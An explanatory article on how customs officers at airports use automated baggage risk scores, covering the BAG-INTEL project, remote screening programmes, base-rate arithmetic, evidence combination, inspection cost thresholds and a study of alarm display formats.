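# Human-machine interfaces for customs officers deciding whether to inspect or release a bag

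## What does a customs officer have to decide, and what does the system add?

Customs services control the goods that travellers bring into a country. At an airport, much of this work concerns baggage. For each arriving bag, a customs officer decides whether to open it and search it by hand or let it go. "Officer" here always means a customs officer, while "screeners" are the airport and metro security employees who read X-ray images. Researchers have done most of their experiments on screeners.

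The officer is looking for contraband. Martel, a Swiss company that handles communication for an EU research project on baggage control, defines contraband as goods that are illegal to import or that the traveller failed to declare. Its examples are drugs, tobacco, endangered species, raw food and currency. Officers have so far picked bags based mainly on experience, travellers' behaviour and the appearance of their luggage, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Martel adds that staff sometimes judge a whole flight to be risky and scan all its baggage.

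Automated scanning gives the officer advice about a bag before its owner picks it up. Software examines the scan, adds whatever else customs knows, and gives the bag a risk score, a number or grade for how likely the bag is to hold contraband. If the score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alarm.

BAG-INTEL, the project Martel works for, set out to build such a system between September 2023 and August 2026. Its 24 partners from eight countries include customs or tax authorities from Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Italy and Spain, and the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection. CORDIS's *AI-based tools to streamline airport customs control* describes planned tests at a small, a medium-sized and a big airport. The three airports are Billund in Denmark, Thessaloniki in Greece and Madrid-Barajas in Spain. The project aims to find more contraband and open fewer clean bags without hiring more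 officers. Martel states a stronger aim, inspecting only the bags that contain contraband, which no detector achieves. Martel (2026) reported that the project would enter its final evaluation in August 2026 and that a successor, CustomAI, had been running since November 2025.

### From the aircraft to the carousel

By the time handlers put a suitcase on the conveyor belt at one of these airports, customs may already know something about it. Airlines keep a Passenger Name Record for each booking, and police forces keep databases of suspicious travel patterns and links to organised crime. Martel's *Entering the border management domain through participation in BAG-INTEL* gives two examples of what comparing these records can reveal: an illogical flight route and a passenger's connection to drug crime. *Bag-Intel prepares for third project at Madrid-Barajas Airport* (Bielby, 2024) describes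 a plan at Thessaloniki to read each bag's tag with a handheld device just before the scan, which supplies details such as the departure airport. All of this information is about the traveller and the journey, not the contents of the suitcase. Much of it exists before the aircraft lands, so it need not take up the officer's time.

The Billund set-up also includes a sniffer dog before the scanner, and the handler's input counts as another indicator for the bag.

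The bag is then scanned. An ordinary X-ray machine produces a flat picture in which objects overlap, while a computed tomography (CT) scanner produces a three-dimensional one. BAG-INTEL's software measures how strongly each part of the bag absorbs the X-rays, which is a clue to the material, and searches the image for the shapes of known objects. The partners want it to recognise drugs, cigarettes and currency, among other things. They started with drugs. *Consortium receives EU funding to develop narcotic detection system for passenger baggage* (Bielby, 2023) described a system for detecting narcotics automatically. CORDIS reports that by February 2025 the partners had scanned drugs provided by a customs service and were training the software on the results.

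This is also where an officer first enters the process. Officers supervise the assessment and may notice something in the image that the software did not flag. Martel lists the officer's observation as one of four sources of the risk level, along with outside data, the scanner and the dog handler. The officer is therefore in the odd position of both contributing to the score and having to judge it. There is little time to do either, because the suitcase will be on the carousel within minutes and the next bag is right behind it on the belt.

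The system merges the indicators into one overall risk level, which is then used to decide whether the suitcase is suitable for manual inspection. Martel does not say who makes that decision. CORDIS describes the system as decision support, which implies that an officer does, but the term could describe either a screen that shows "inspect" in red or one that shows an officer the reasons for concern.

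Two further components show information to people. One is a real-time display for officers on duty, and the partners had a first version by February 2025. The other is a digital twin, a computer model of the arrivals area that lets managers watch the flow of travellers and baggage and try out changes. The first twin covers the part of Thessaloniki airport that receives flights from outside the Schengen area. The twin helps managers plan operations but does little for an officer deciding whether to inspect a bag.

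### Finding the suitcase again

The alarm concerns a bag on a belt, but officers inspect the bag later, in the customs area, when the traveller has collected it and is walking towards the exit. Martel calls finding the right bag at that point the main challenge for customs.

One established method is to attach a radio tag to a suspicious bag right after the scan, so that a detector near the exit sounds when the bag passes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), who work for the scanner manufacturer Nuctech, describe this method in *MVB*. It is simple for the officer, because the alarm identifies the bag to inspect. But tags can come off or fail to register, and attaching them takes labour. Martel points out that staff must also remove each tag after the inspection, or the traveller would face another search on the next trip.

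Cameras can replace the tag. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, three cameras photograph each bag as it enters the scanner, and four at each exit gate photograph it again as the traveller walks through. Software then compares the exit picture with the earlier ones. The researchers collected 22,660 images of 4,519 bags at a real airport and set aside 500 bags for testing. Given one exit picture, their best model ranked the right bag first 50% of the time. *BagDINO* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2026) later reached 87% on the same dataset, close to the best published result its authors found, 88.7%. The BagDINO system ranked the right bag among the first five candidates 96% of the time. When the system was confident but wrong, it had typically confused suitcases of similar shape, material and colour.

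Barletta and colleagues were working on lost luggage, so their results should be applied to customs with care. Every exit picture in their test has a true match among the 500 bags. At a real exit, people also carry hand luggage that never went through the scanner on the belt, and the software has to recognise that it has no match. However, a customs gate has several cameras, and combining their pictures may work better than using a single one. A wrong match can stop the owner of a clean bag or let the flagged bag through, however good the scan was. An officer who sees the earlier photograph next to the bag can catch some of these mistakes, but people can't tell apart two black suitcases of the same make either.

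### The officer's choice and its four outcomes

At the exit, the officer sees the bag and its owner together, perhaps for the first time, and has a few seconds to decide before they walk past. Stopping the traveller takes minutes of an officer's time and delays someone who may have done nothing wrong. A decision to release is effectively final, because the traveller then leaves the airport.

Manual inspection usually settles the question, but not always at once. *上海海关查验迈入“秒级时代”，“关查”智能体成国门“火眼金睛”* (浦东观察, July 2026) describes an officer at Shanghai's Pudong airport who opened a traveller's baggage and found a large number of live insects, but could not tell whether they were legal. He photographed them with an AI identification tool, which found 17 species of longhorn beetle among them, including a quarantine pest that China bans. Officers there used to look insects up in reference books or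 send samples away. Now the tool makes the first identification from appearance, and specialists check it.

After the inspection, the officer records what it found. BAG-INTEL's partners designed a database for these results and a learning component that uses them to refine the system. By February 2025 they had a preliminary mock-up of the database. The records cover only the bags that officers opened, so there is no record of whether a released bag held cocaine.

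*Risk-based Customs' Intrusive Inspection Decision Making* (2025), a conference paper from the project, names the two errors that matter here: missing a bag with illegal substances and opening a clean one. With the two correct results, there are four possible outcomes. If a bag holds contraband, an alarm is a hit and no alarm is a miss. If the bag is clean, an alarm is a false alarm and no alarm is a correct release. The following table shows these outcomes for 10,000 bags, using invented numbers.

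| | Bag holds contraband (100) | Bag is clean (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 80 hits | 495 false alarms |
| System stays silent | 20 misses | 9,405 correct releases |

Three rates describe such a table. Prevalence is the share of all bags that hold contraband, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The hit rate is the share of bags with contraband that the system flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean bags that the system flags, here 495 in 9,900, or 5%. This does not mean that 5% of alarms are false. If customs lowers the threshold for flagging a bag, hits and false alarms both rise.

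The same four terms apply to the officer's decision, and the officer's result can differ from the system's. An officer who dismisses a correct alarm turns the system's hit into a miss. An officer who opens a bag the system did not flag, because the traveller's story makes no sense, may turn a miss into a hit. The officer's decisions determine the final results, but vendors usually report figures for the system alone.

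### What is in use in 2026

Current systems differ most in when they scan the bag, and so in how long anyone has to consider the scan.

The United States moved the scan to the departure airport. Under a programme called International Remote Baggage Screening, the airline or airport sends images of checked bags to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose officers review them while the aircraft is in the air. The service from Incheon airport in Seoul began in August 2025, according to AviationPros' *Incheon Launches First Cross-Border Remote Baggage Screening System with U.S. Customs*. A year later PNNL (2026), the US national laboratory that helped develop the system, listed flights from Seoul to Atlanta, Minneapolis and Detroit and from London to Atlanta. The programme added the Doha to New York route on 24 July 2026, according to Centre for Aviation's *US CBP implements IRBS programme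 for Qatar Airways Doha-New York JFK service* (2026).

PNNL's *International Remote Baggage Screening* describes officers of CBP and of the Transportation Security Administration, the US aviation security agency, reviewing CT images themselves before the passenger arrives. A bag with a connecting flight goes straight to that flight unless CBP refers it for inspection. The system mainly gives officers more time, because on a long flight they have hours to review the whole load, while an officer beside a belt has minutes. However, officers reviewing images remotely can't see the traveller and must wait until landing to ask questions.

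Shenzhen airport scans bags later, on the ground. X-ray and CT machines in the sorting line examine every arriving checked bag before reclaim, as Shenzhen Daily's *International arrival area of Shenzhen Airport adopts 'pre-inspection' system* (2026) reports. This system is close to BAG-INTEL's design and is in daily operation. 王 (2026), in *深圳机场启用行李“先期机检”，入境过海关无需“搬箱过机*, adds that image-reading software picks out the high-risk bags and that customs releases the great majority directly. 王 does not mention whether an officer looks at the images the software has passed. If nobody does, customs releases most travellers' bags on the software's output alone, and officers decide only about the rest.

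Officers have the least time to decide on hand baggage. At Wuhan's Tianhe airport, travellers walk through a channel that checks their temperature and scans their hand baggage. *武汉天河机场海关智慧旅检提效口岸通关* (吴 and 詹, 2026) gives a time of 5 to 8 seconds for a traveller with a normal temperature and nothing to declare, and states that the channel has halved total clearance time. It lists image reading among the channel's functions without saying whether software or an officer does it, but at that pace an officer would have time for only one glance. Officers take travellers with a fever or declared symptoms aside for further checks. When the scan of a transfer passenger's checked bag shows something abnormal, a status display directs the passenger to the customs inspection area.

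Fuzhou's airport opened a similar system in its new terminal on 16 September 2026. *全国首个海关场景内网部署旅检AI智能体中台投运* (朱 and 杜, 2026) reports an 8-second bag scan, entry in as little as 15 seconds, a module that matches bags to passengers, and a recognition accuracy above 98%. The accuracy figure is for a product of CGN Begood, the company that built the system, and is not defined. It could be the share of drugs the software recognises in test images, or the share of all bags it classifies correctly. A high score on the second measure would mean little, because in the table above a system that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of bags correctly and find nothing. An officer, or a customs service buying such a system, needs the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately for each kind of goods. The lack of common measures is a wider problem. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons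 Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) summarises an independent study of weapons detection in baggage scanners that also recommends clarity on performance and testing standards.

### How customs differs from aviation security

Customs and aviation security increasingly use the same scan. At Fuzhou, one scanner feeds two screens, one for each service. Delta Air Lines' *Seoul Incheon (ICN) Checked Baggage X-Ray Images* explains that the images CBP receives come from the regular security screening at Incheon. But the two services use the images to answer different questions. Martel judges that security scanning of outgoing bags is much further developed than customs scanning of incoming ones.

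A customs officer looks for a far wider range of goods than a security screener, who looks for things that could harm people on board, chiefly weapons and explosives. The BAG-INTEL paper on inspection decisions deliberately limits its list to narcotics, tobacco, banknotes, gold and polymers, which leaves out the beetles, as well as the raw food and endangered species in Martel's definition. Software trained to detect one kind of goods may be no help in finding another. If the system raises no alert, the officer knows only that it found nothing on its list.

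Some of the goods are also legal once the traveller has declared them. A security screener can act on the presence of a bomb alone, but a customs officer who sees money in a suitcase still has to find out what the traveller declared. Better image recognition cannot provide that information, because banknotes look the same on a scan whether or not they were declared.

Customs and aviation security also differ in how much harm each kind of error does. A bomb that a screener misses can bring down an aircraft, so security can justify many false alarms to avoid one miss. The bag a customs officer checks has already landed, so a miss rarely endangers a flight, although it may have serious results such as drugs on the street, lost duty or an invasive beetle in a forest. False alarms matter more by comparison because there are few inspection staff. Customs at Wuhan's airport handled 742,800 travellers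 in both directions in the first half of 2026, or about 4,100 a day. If each had one clean bag, a false alarm rate of 5% would produce about 200 needless inspections a day.

These differences affect how well experiments on screeners apply to customs officers. Findings about what people can see in an X-ray image should carry over fairly well, at least where the goods are similar, because the images are much the same and sometimes identical. Findings about how readily people act on an alarm are less safe to apply, because a screener who releases a bag has a possible disaster in mind, while a customs officer has to consider the queue, how many colleagues are free, and the chance that the traveller has only bought too many cigarettes.

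## What does a risk score say about a bag?

A score of 70 next to a suitcase on the officer's screen means that the suitcase probably holds contraband only if the score is a calibrated probability. Most people would read it that way whether or not it is calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 70% of all bags scored 70% hold contraband, about 5% of bags scored 5% do, and so on along the whole scale.

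The 70 could also be a rank, meaning that the bag looks riskier than 70% of the bags on the flight. An officer with time to open one of two bags then knows which to choose, but not whether either is worth opening, because even a flight with no contraband has a top-ranked bag. Or the 70 could be an arbitrary index, a total of points such as 40 for an odd route and 30 for a dense object in the scan. A bag with 70 points is more suspicious than a bag with 35, at least in the judgement of whoever assigned the points. It need not be twice as risky, and the total alone doesn't show how many such bags contain contraband.

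Some systems give no number. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes if-then rules, written with subject experts, that pick out higher-risk goods declarations. For example, if a shipment has an abnormal weight, someone checks the declaration by hand and may select the shipment for a fuller inspection. Such a rule can be sensible, but "higher risk" could mean that one in three flagged shipments has a problem, or one in three thousand.

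Customs can turn an index or a rank into a probability by finding what share of the bags at each score held contraband, although inspection records cover only the bags that officers chose to open. To be useful, a calibrated score must also distinguish higher-risk bags from lower-risk ones. If 1 bag in 200 holds contraband, a system that gives every bag a score of 0.5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help officers choose which bags to inspect.

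### Why most alarms are false

An alarm is the simplest kind of score, with only two values, and its meaning depends heavily on how rare contraband is. If 10,000 bags arrive and 1 in 200 is loaded, meaning it holds contraband, then 50 are loaded and 9,950 are clean. A system with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7% would flag about 38 of the loaded bags and about 697 of the clean ones, so only about 1 in 20 alarms would be correct.

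An officer looking at a flagged bag needs to know the share of flagged bags that are loaded, which is 5%. This figure is easy to confuse with the 75% hit rate, the share of loaded bags that are flagged. The 5% is low because clean bags outnumber loaded ones by 199 to 1, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms. Officers who open nearly nineteen clean bags for each loaded one may well stop taking the alarm seriously.

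An alarm still raises the chance that a bag holds contraband from 0.5% to 5%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.14%. *Inspecting less to inspect better* reports that customs services in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal opened large numbers of shipping containers and generally found fraud in fewer than 3% of them. The comparison is loose, because containers differ from bags and container fraud includes false paperwork, but it suggests that finding contraband in 5% of bag inspections is a fairly good result.

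The chance that an alarm is correct depends on the share of bags on the flight that are loaded. About 0.5% of alarms are correct if 1 bag in 2,000 is loaded, compared with about 36% if 1 in 20 is. The false alarm rate may also vary between flights. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage*, which deals with explosives at US airports, notes that such rates vary with the airport, the destination, the time of day and the season. A score that customs calibrated on winter flights into Billund may therefore be wrong for summer flights into Madrid.

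With contraband this rare, reducing false alarms helps the officer more than increasing hits. In the example, raising the hit rate from 75% to 100% increases the share of correct alarms only from 5% to under 7%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 7% to 1% increases it to 27%. The higher hit rate would still be worthwhile because it would catch about 12 more loaded bags, but officers would hardly notice the difference in their daily work.

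### A detector that finds 92% of samples

News reports on detectors tend to give the hit rate first. In June 2026 a team led by Vanessa Pirotta, a marine biologist at Macquarie University in Sydney, published a study of software that looks for shark fins, seahorses and sea cucumbers in three-dimensional X-ray scans of luggage. The software identified the samples 92% of the time, with a false positive rate of about 13%, according to Scientific American's *Can AI detect smuggled sea cucumbers?* (2026). The study tested the software alone, without officers or screeners. Rapiscan, which makes the scanner, paid for the study.

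The team had 68 samples of dead animals, most of them from museum collections and originally seized from smugglers. Mongabay's *Thinking how traffickers think* (2026) reports about 3,500 bags with a sample and 2,400 without. *Seahorses and shark fins are illegally trafficked* (Pirotta, 2026) reports a total of 298 scans, plus a training set derived from the samples. The two counts may be consistent. Scientific American's captions mention scans of animals that the team inserted into images of bags, so many of the 5,900 bags were probably composites.

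Either way, 6 in 10 bags in the set are loaded, far more than in an arrivals hall. With Mongabay's mix, a detector with these two rates would raise about 3,220 correct alarms and 312 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. If 1 bag in 200 were loaded, the same detector would raise 46 correct alarms and about 1,290 false ones in 10,000 bags, so only 3.4% would be correct. Marine wildlife alone is surely rarer than all contraband together, and if 1 bag in 1,000 were loaded, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct.

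An alarm from the Macquarie detector (92%) would be weaker evidence against a bag than one from the hypothetical detector (75%), because the Macquarie detector flags nearly twice as many clean bags.

Mongabay reports hit rates of 95 to 96% for shark fins and seahorses and 86% for sea cucumbers, which vary more in shape. The false alarm rate was 9% for seahorses and 1 to 2% for each of the other two. (These rates add up to between 11% and 13%, so the overall 13% is probably the chance that a clean bag sets off an alarm for any of the three animals.) Suppose 1 bag in 200 held seahorses and 1 in 200 held sea cucumbers. About 5% of seahorse alarms and at least 18% of sea cucumber alarms would then be correct, so a sea cucumber alarm would deserve more attention than a seahorse alarm, even though the software misses sea cucumbers most often.

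A detector's hit rate can also fall on real bags. *Detecting illegal wildlife trafficking via real time tomography 3D X-ray imaging* (Pirotta, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported a hit rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 1.6% for software that looked for lizards, birds and fish. *Detect and Trace* (Meagher, Cincotta and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of that software on 48 parcels that Australian officials had picked out of the outgoing mail as suspicious. One version detected wildlife in 10 parcels (21%). The other, whose training set had 78 more lizard examples, detected it in 27 (56%). The researchers suspect that the training images were less cluttered than real parcels. They scanned no clean parcels, so the trial gives neither a false alarm rate nor the share of alarms that would be correct in the mail stream. Smugglers' parcels differ from suitcases, but the drop from 82% to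 56% is a good reason for customs agencies to retest a detector on the bags they screen.

Technical papers on X-ray detection often leave out the figure an officer needs. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten detectors on six public image sets and scored them by mean average precision. This measure summarises, over many thresholds and kinds of object, how many of the software's detections are correct and how many objects it finds. It is useful for ranking detectors on the same images, but it depends on the mix of images. Only 0.85% of the more than one million images in SIXray, a well-known set, show illicit objects. A figure from a set like that would be closer to what customs can expect than one from a set where many images show knives.

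### Adding a second piece of evidence

An officer usually has more evidence than the scan, such as a dog's alert or a note about the traveller's route. Likelihood ratios are the standard way to combine such evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the bag is loaded, divided by its probability if the bag is clean. For the X-ray alarm in the first example, the ratio is 0.75/0.07, or about 10.7.

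The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of loaded bags for each clean one. Before the scan the odds are 1 to 199. The alarm keeps 75% of the loaded bags in view and 7% of the clean ones, so it multiplies the odds by 10.7:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The resulting odds are 1 to 18.6, or about 5%, the same as before. Suppose a dog then alerts to the same bag, and that dogs alert to 80% of loaded bags and 4% of clean ones, a ratio of 20. If the dog's errors are independent of the scanner's, the officer can multiply the odds by 20 as well.

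| Evidence | Loaded to clean | Probability of contraband |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| X-ray alarm | 1 to 18.6 | 5% |
| X-ray alarm, dog alerts | 1 to 0.93 | 52% |
| X-ray alarm, dog does not alert | 1 to 89 | 1% |

The dog's alert alone would put the probability that the bag contains contraband at only about 9%. The two weak signals together make the bag slightly more likely to contain contraband than not. If the dog doesn't react, the probability falls most of the way back to its starting value.

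The ratio of 20 is an assumption, and published figures on dogs seldom provide a measured one. Adelaide University's *Sniffer dogs team up with air sampling device to tackle wildlife trafficking* (2026) reports almost 98% accuracy for dogs that sniffed air drawn from sealed shipping containers. If half the samples came from loaded containers, 98% accuracy could mean a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 2%, a ratio of 49, or equally 100% and 4%, a ratio of 25. A dog working along a moving belt may have a lower ratio than either.

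The same arithmetic corrects a score from software trained on an unrealistic mix of bags. If a detector is trained on Mongabay's mix, with 6 loaded bags in 10, and is well calibrated on that mix, it gives a bag a probability of 90% when the evidence in the image multiplies the odds by about 6. Where 1 bag in 200 is loaded, the same evidence gives a probability of 3%, so an officer who believes the 90% overestimates the probability by a factor of 30.

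### When two signals are really one

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent among loaded bags and among clean ones. Among clean bags, for example, a false alarm from the scanner must not make a false alert from the dog more likely.

Multiplying the ratios could mislead an officer if food sets off both the scanner and the dog. The National Research Council lists foodstuffs, cosmetics, books and shoes among the possible causes of false alarms to examine in baggage scanners. Suppose that cured sausage tends to trigger the scanner and also interests the dog. If the dog's false alerts were independent of the scanner's, it would alert to 4% of the 697 clean bags that the scanner flagged, or 28 bags. Suppose the sausage raises that to 20%, or 139 bags. In both cases, the dog also alerts to 30 of the 38 flagged bags that contain contraband. An officer who multiplies the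 ratios would expect contraband in 52% of the bags with both signals, but in the second case would find it in only 18%.

The problem is worse when two programs read the same scan, because the same dense objects are likely to confuse both. Suppose each program detects 75% of the bags that contain contraband and falsely flags 7% of the rest. If their alarms were independent, a bag flagged by both would have a 37% chance of containing contraband. But if the second program agrees with 90% of the first one's hits and 60% of its false alarms, the chance is about 7%, hardly more than when one program alone flags the bag.

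Repeating the measurement can help if something about it changes. A US National Academies report on reducing false alarms in checked baggage considers passing a bag through the CT scanner several times, in a slightly different position each time. More cross-sections usually make it easier to tell a threat from a harmless object. Rescanning may remove errors caused by the angle of the slices, but it won't remove a false alarm caused by the density of a block of cheese, because that density is the same from every angle.

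Combining different types of sensor is more promising, though they can still share errors. Phoenix airport linked metal detectors, CT scanners, explosives-trace detectors and cameras to one security station. The National Academies' *Fusion of Security System Data to Improve Airport Security* (2007) proposes merging the outputs as well as displaying them. One of its examples combines a metal detector's alert with a CT scan. A harmless lump of metal could show up in both, so a system that merges them needs data on how often both are wrong together, as well as each sensor's separate error rates.

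For customs, the safest assumption is that signals from the same source count as one piece of evidence. If an officer sees a suspicious shape where the software has already flagged one, that is partly the same evidence again, because both judgments come from the same X-ray image. A traveller's nervous answer to a question is more likely to be new evidence.

### How BAG-INTEL calculates its overall risk

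BAG-INTEL has published a method for merging its indicators. *Risk-based Customs' Intrusive Inspection Decision Making* explains the method to customs professionals as well as engineers.

The method takes three indicators of how likely a bag is to hold illegal substances, one each from external intelligence, the sniffer dog and the X-ray scan. It aggregates them into one global indicator using probability calculations, which the paper calls deductive, and the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which it calls inductive.

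AHP is a general method for turning people's judgements into weights. Experts compare the criteria two at a time and state how much more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose they judge the scan to be twice as important as the dog and four times as important as the intelligence, and the dog twice as important as the intelligence. The scan, dog and intelligence then get weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. These comparisons are perfectly consistent, but real ones seldom are, so the method calculates the weights that fit best and measures how inconsistent the judgements are.

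This is a practical way to start when there are few records of past inspections, as with any new system. Experienced officers know things about dogs and scanners that no database contains. However, the weights express importance, not likelihood ratios. If a system used them to average the indicators, the result would be too low whenever independent signals agree. In the example above, the X-ray alarm alone gives 5% and the dog alone gives 9%. Any weighted average of the two lies between 5% and 9%, while the correct answer is 52%. Customs therefore has to compare the global indicator with what officers find in the bags before treating it as a probability.

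The paper does not yet make that comparison, because it tested the algorithm on simulated values for the three indicators. Such a test can show that the calculation runs and responds sensibly when an input changes, but not that bags with high scores contain contraband more often.

The merging step uses no AI and processes only numbers, with no personal or biometric data. AI is used earlier, in the software that reads the scans and in the model that derives risk levels from external data, which CORDIS described in early 2025 as still under development and testing. The simplicity of the merging step helps officers because someone can trace how much each indicator contributed. The paper leaves out the officer's own observation, although Martel includes it among the sources of the risk level. This makes sense if officers are to weigh the score against what they see, because the observation would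 otherwise count twice.

### When is a bag worth opening?

The decision to inspect a bag depends on more than a probability. The officer, or more realistically the customs service, also has to decide how much an interception is worth and how much of a burden an inspection is.

Call the probability of contraband p, the value of intercepting it V and the cost of an inspection C. The cost includes the officer's time and the delay to the traveller. Releasing the bag is the baseline, with a value of zero. Opening a loaded bag gains V − C, and opening a clean one loses C. The average result of opening bags with probability p is

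p(V − C) − (1 − p)C = pV − C

so an inspection pays when pV is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/V.

Suppose an inspection costs €20 and an interception is worth €1,000, so the break-even probability is 2%. A bag with a 5% risk is 95% likely to be clean but still worth opening, because the expected gain of €50 is more than the €20 cost. If officers open 100 such bags, they spend €2,000 and make about five interceptions, worth €5,000 in total. They also stop about 95 innocent travellers. If customs thinks €20 doesn't fully account for that harm, it should assign a higher cost to each inspection. At €60, the break-even probability is 6%, and the same bag should be released.

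Whether to search a bag also depends on the suspected goods. If intercepting a piece of cheese is worth €100 and a search costs €20, the break-even probability is 20%, so officers should release a bag with a 5% probability of containing it. If a search finds the contraband only 90% of the time, V, the value of interception, should be multiplied by 0.9.

Putting a number on V is the hard part. Unpaid duty on cigarettes is easy to calculate, but how to value the harm from a kilogram of heroin or a foreign beetle is a policy question that an officer can't settle beside the belt. Customs services are still better placed than aviation security, because they make seizures regularly and can check their estimates against them. The National Research Council proposes expected cost as a yardstick for changes to baggage screening too, but notes that there are no meaningful data on the cost of a bomb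 on board and only limited data on the detection of real threats.

With a calibrated score, customs can set the alarm threshold at the break-even probability. It should not judge the threshold by the average share of correct alarms. If customs lowers the threshold in the 10,000-bag example and gets 500 more alarms, 5 of them correct, the average falls from 5% to 3.4%, still above the 2% break-even. But the added bags have a risk of only 1%, so they are not worth opening.

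All this assumes that officers can open every bag worth opening. If the 734 alarms come in a period when staff can open only 200 bags, the break-even probability no longer determines which ones they open. They should instead open the 200 with the highest risk. A yes-or-no alarm doesn't rank the flagged bags, and officers who picked 200 of the 734 at random would find about 10 of the 38 loaded ones. A risk score can do better, even if it is badly calibrated, as long as it ranks riskier bags higher.

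When the goods differ in importance, the ranking should use p times V, where p is the probability that the bag contains the goods and V is the value of intercepting them. A bag with a 5% chance of containing drugs worth €1,000 to intercept has an expected value of €50, so it ranks above a bag with a 15% chance of containing cheese worth €100 to intercept, which has an expected value of €15.

Officers beside a belt can't rank the whole day's bags before choosing which to inspect, because the bags arrive one after another. Customs has to use earlier days to estimate the score that about 2% of bags exceed, then raise that cut-off when three flights land together and lower it when officers are idle. BAG-INTEL's targets, listed on CORDIS, include detecting at least 20% more contraband with at least 20% fewer customs staff. If inspections fall by the same proportion as staff, a 20% cut reduces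 the 200 inspections to 160, and the ranking has to be good enough to make up for the 40 bags no longer inspected.

A probability can also show when officers are opening too few or too many bags, which a cut-off by rank hides. On a busy day, bags with a 5% risk may go unopened even though each inspection would have gained €30 on average, which is an argument for more staff. On a quiet day, the top 200 bags may include many with a risk below 2%, and opening them to fill a quota wastes officers' and travellers' time.

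## How should the score appear on the screen?

Suppose a suitcase gets a risk score of 6%, mainly because its X-ray image shows a dense block in one corner. The screen could show this as a number (6%), as a colour band (amber for every bag between 2% and 10%) or as a two-level alarm ("Inspect" or no signal). A graded alarm has several levels of confidence, such as "Warning" for this bag and "Danger" for a riskier one. A location cue would draw a frame around the block.

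| Format | What it keeps | What it loses | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The whole score, so officers can rank any two bags | The reason for the score and its location in the bag | Longest, because the officer has to compare it with a cut-off |
| Colour band | The rough level of risk of every bag | Differences within a band | A glance, if there are few bands |
| Two-level alarm | Which side of the threshold the bag is on | How far above or below it is | A glance |
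| Graded alarm | The side of the threshold and the system's confidence | Differences within a level | A glance, once the officer has learned the levels |
| Location cue | Where to look | How likely the bag is to hold contraband | Saves searching, but the officer has to judge the framed object |

The last column is a judgement based on what the officer has to read and compare, not a measurement.

When officers can't open every flagged bag, they can use a numerical score to rank the bags, which a two-level alarm doesn't allow. But many people would read a score of 6% as reassuringly low, although it is three times the 2% break-even probability in the earlier example. Officers who see the score therefore need to see the cut-off next to it.

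Real displays often combine several formats, which makes it hard to tell from an experiment which one helped.

### Three alarms at a metro checkpoint

The closest experiment to this question comes from metro security. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked graduate students at Tsinghua University to look for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in X-ray images of bags. They had 9 seconds for each image, and 30% of the images showed a forbidden item. A message and a colour bar appeared below the image, and a red rectangle marked any item the system detected.

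Each student judged 100 images with each of three alarms. The two-level alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images on which the system was less confident. In the automated decision version, the system hid the images it classified as safe, and the student rechecked only the rest. Depending on the group, the system classified 70%, 80% or 90% of all images correctly, and the students knew their group's figure.

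Some messages were right much more often than others, which those overall percentages do not show. The table below shows how often each message was right, calculated from the expected message counts in the paper. "Danger" and "Warning" are right if the bag holds a forbidden item, and the other two are right if it does not.

| Message | 70% reliable | 80% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
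| Two-level: Danger | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| Two-level: Safe | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Graded: Danger | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| Graded: Warning | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| Graded: Possible safe | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Graded: Safe | 91% | 95% | 98% |

In the least reliable system, the two-level alarm's "Danger" message was right only half the time. "Danger" was right more often in the graded alarm because that alarm labelled doubtful cases "Warning", which was wrong more often than right in all three systems. The paper describes "Danger" and "Safe" as conveying the same information in both alarms, but this doesn't match the counts. The graded alarm's two middle messages appeared on 64 of 100 images at 70% reliability, 36 at 80% and 16 at 90%.

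Zhou measured the students' performance as sensitivity, written d′, which describes how well a person or machine tells loaded bags from clean ones, whatever the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The system alone had a d′ of 1.05, 1.68 or 2.56. Students with the two-level alarm reached about 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8, respectively. They did better than the system each time, but the margin shrank as the system's d′ rose.

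With the graded alarm, d′ rose between 70% and 80% reliability, then fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below what the system achieved alone. If someone wrongly flags 10% of clean bags, a d′ of 2.8 means finding about 94% of the forbidden items, and a d′ of 1.87 means finding about 72%. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference between the two alarms was not statistically significant. Response times did not differ significantly either.

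After each alarm, the students rated their trust in it on five scales. The group with the 70% system rated the graded alarm highest for competence, faith and perceived reliability. In interviews, they said they wanted more information even if it slowed them down, and felt they had to check every "Safe" image carefully. On all five scales, the 80% group rated the two-level alarm highest and the 90% group rated the automated decision highest. Only the difference in perceived reliability at 90% was statistically reliable, so the other results are tentative.

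### Why did grading hurt at 90%?

Zhou argues that when a system is nearly always right, people do well by following it, and the extra levels only add doubt and stress. This is plausible, but the middle messages alone cannot explain the drop. If the students had followed every "Danger" and "Safe" and tossed a coin on the 16 images with a middle message, their d′ would still have been about 2.4. To get down to 1.87 through errors on those images alone, they would have had to judge about 85% of them wrongly, so they must also have gone against many of the confident messages. Perhaps occasionally seeing "Possible safe" made them doubt a plain "Safe", but the experiment did not test that.

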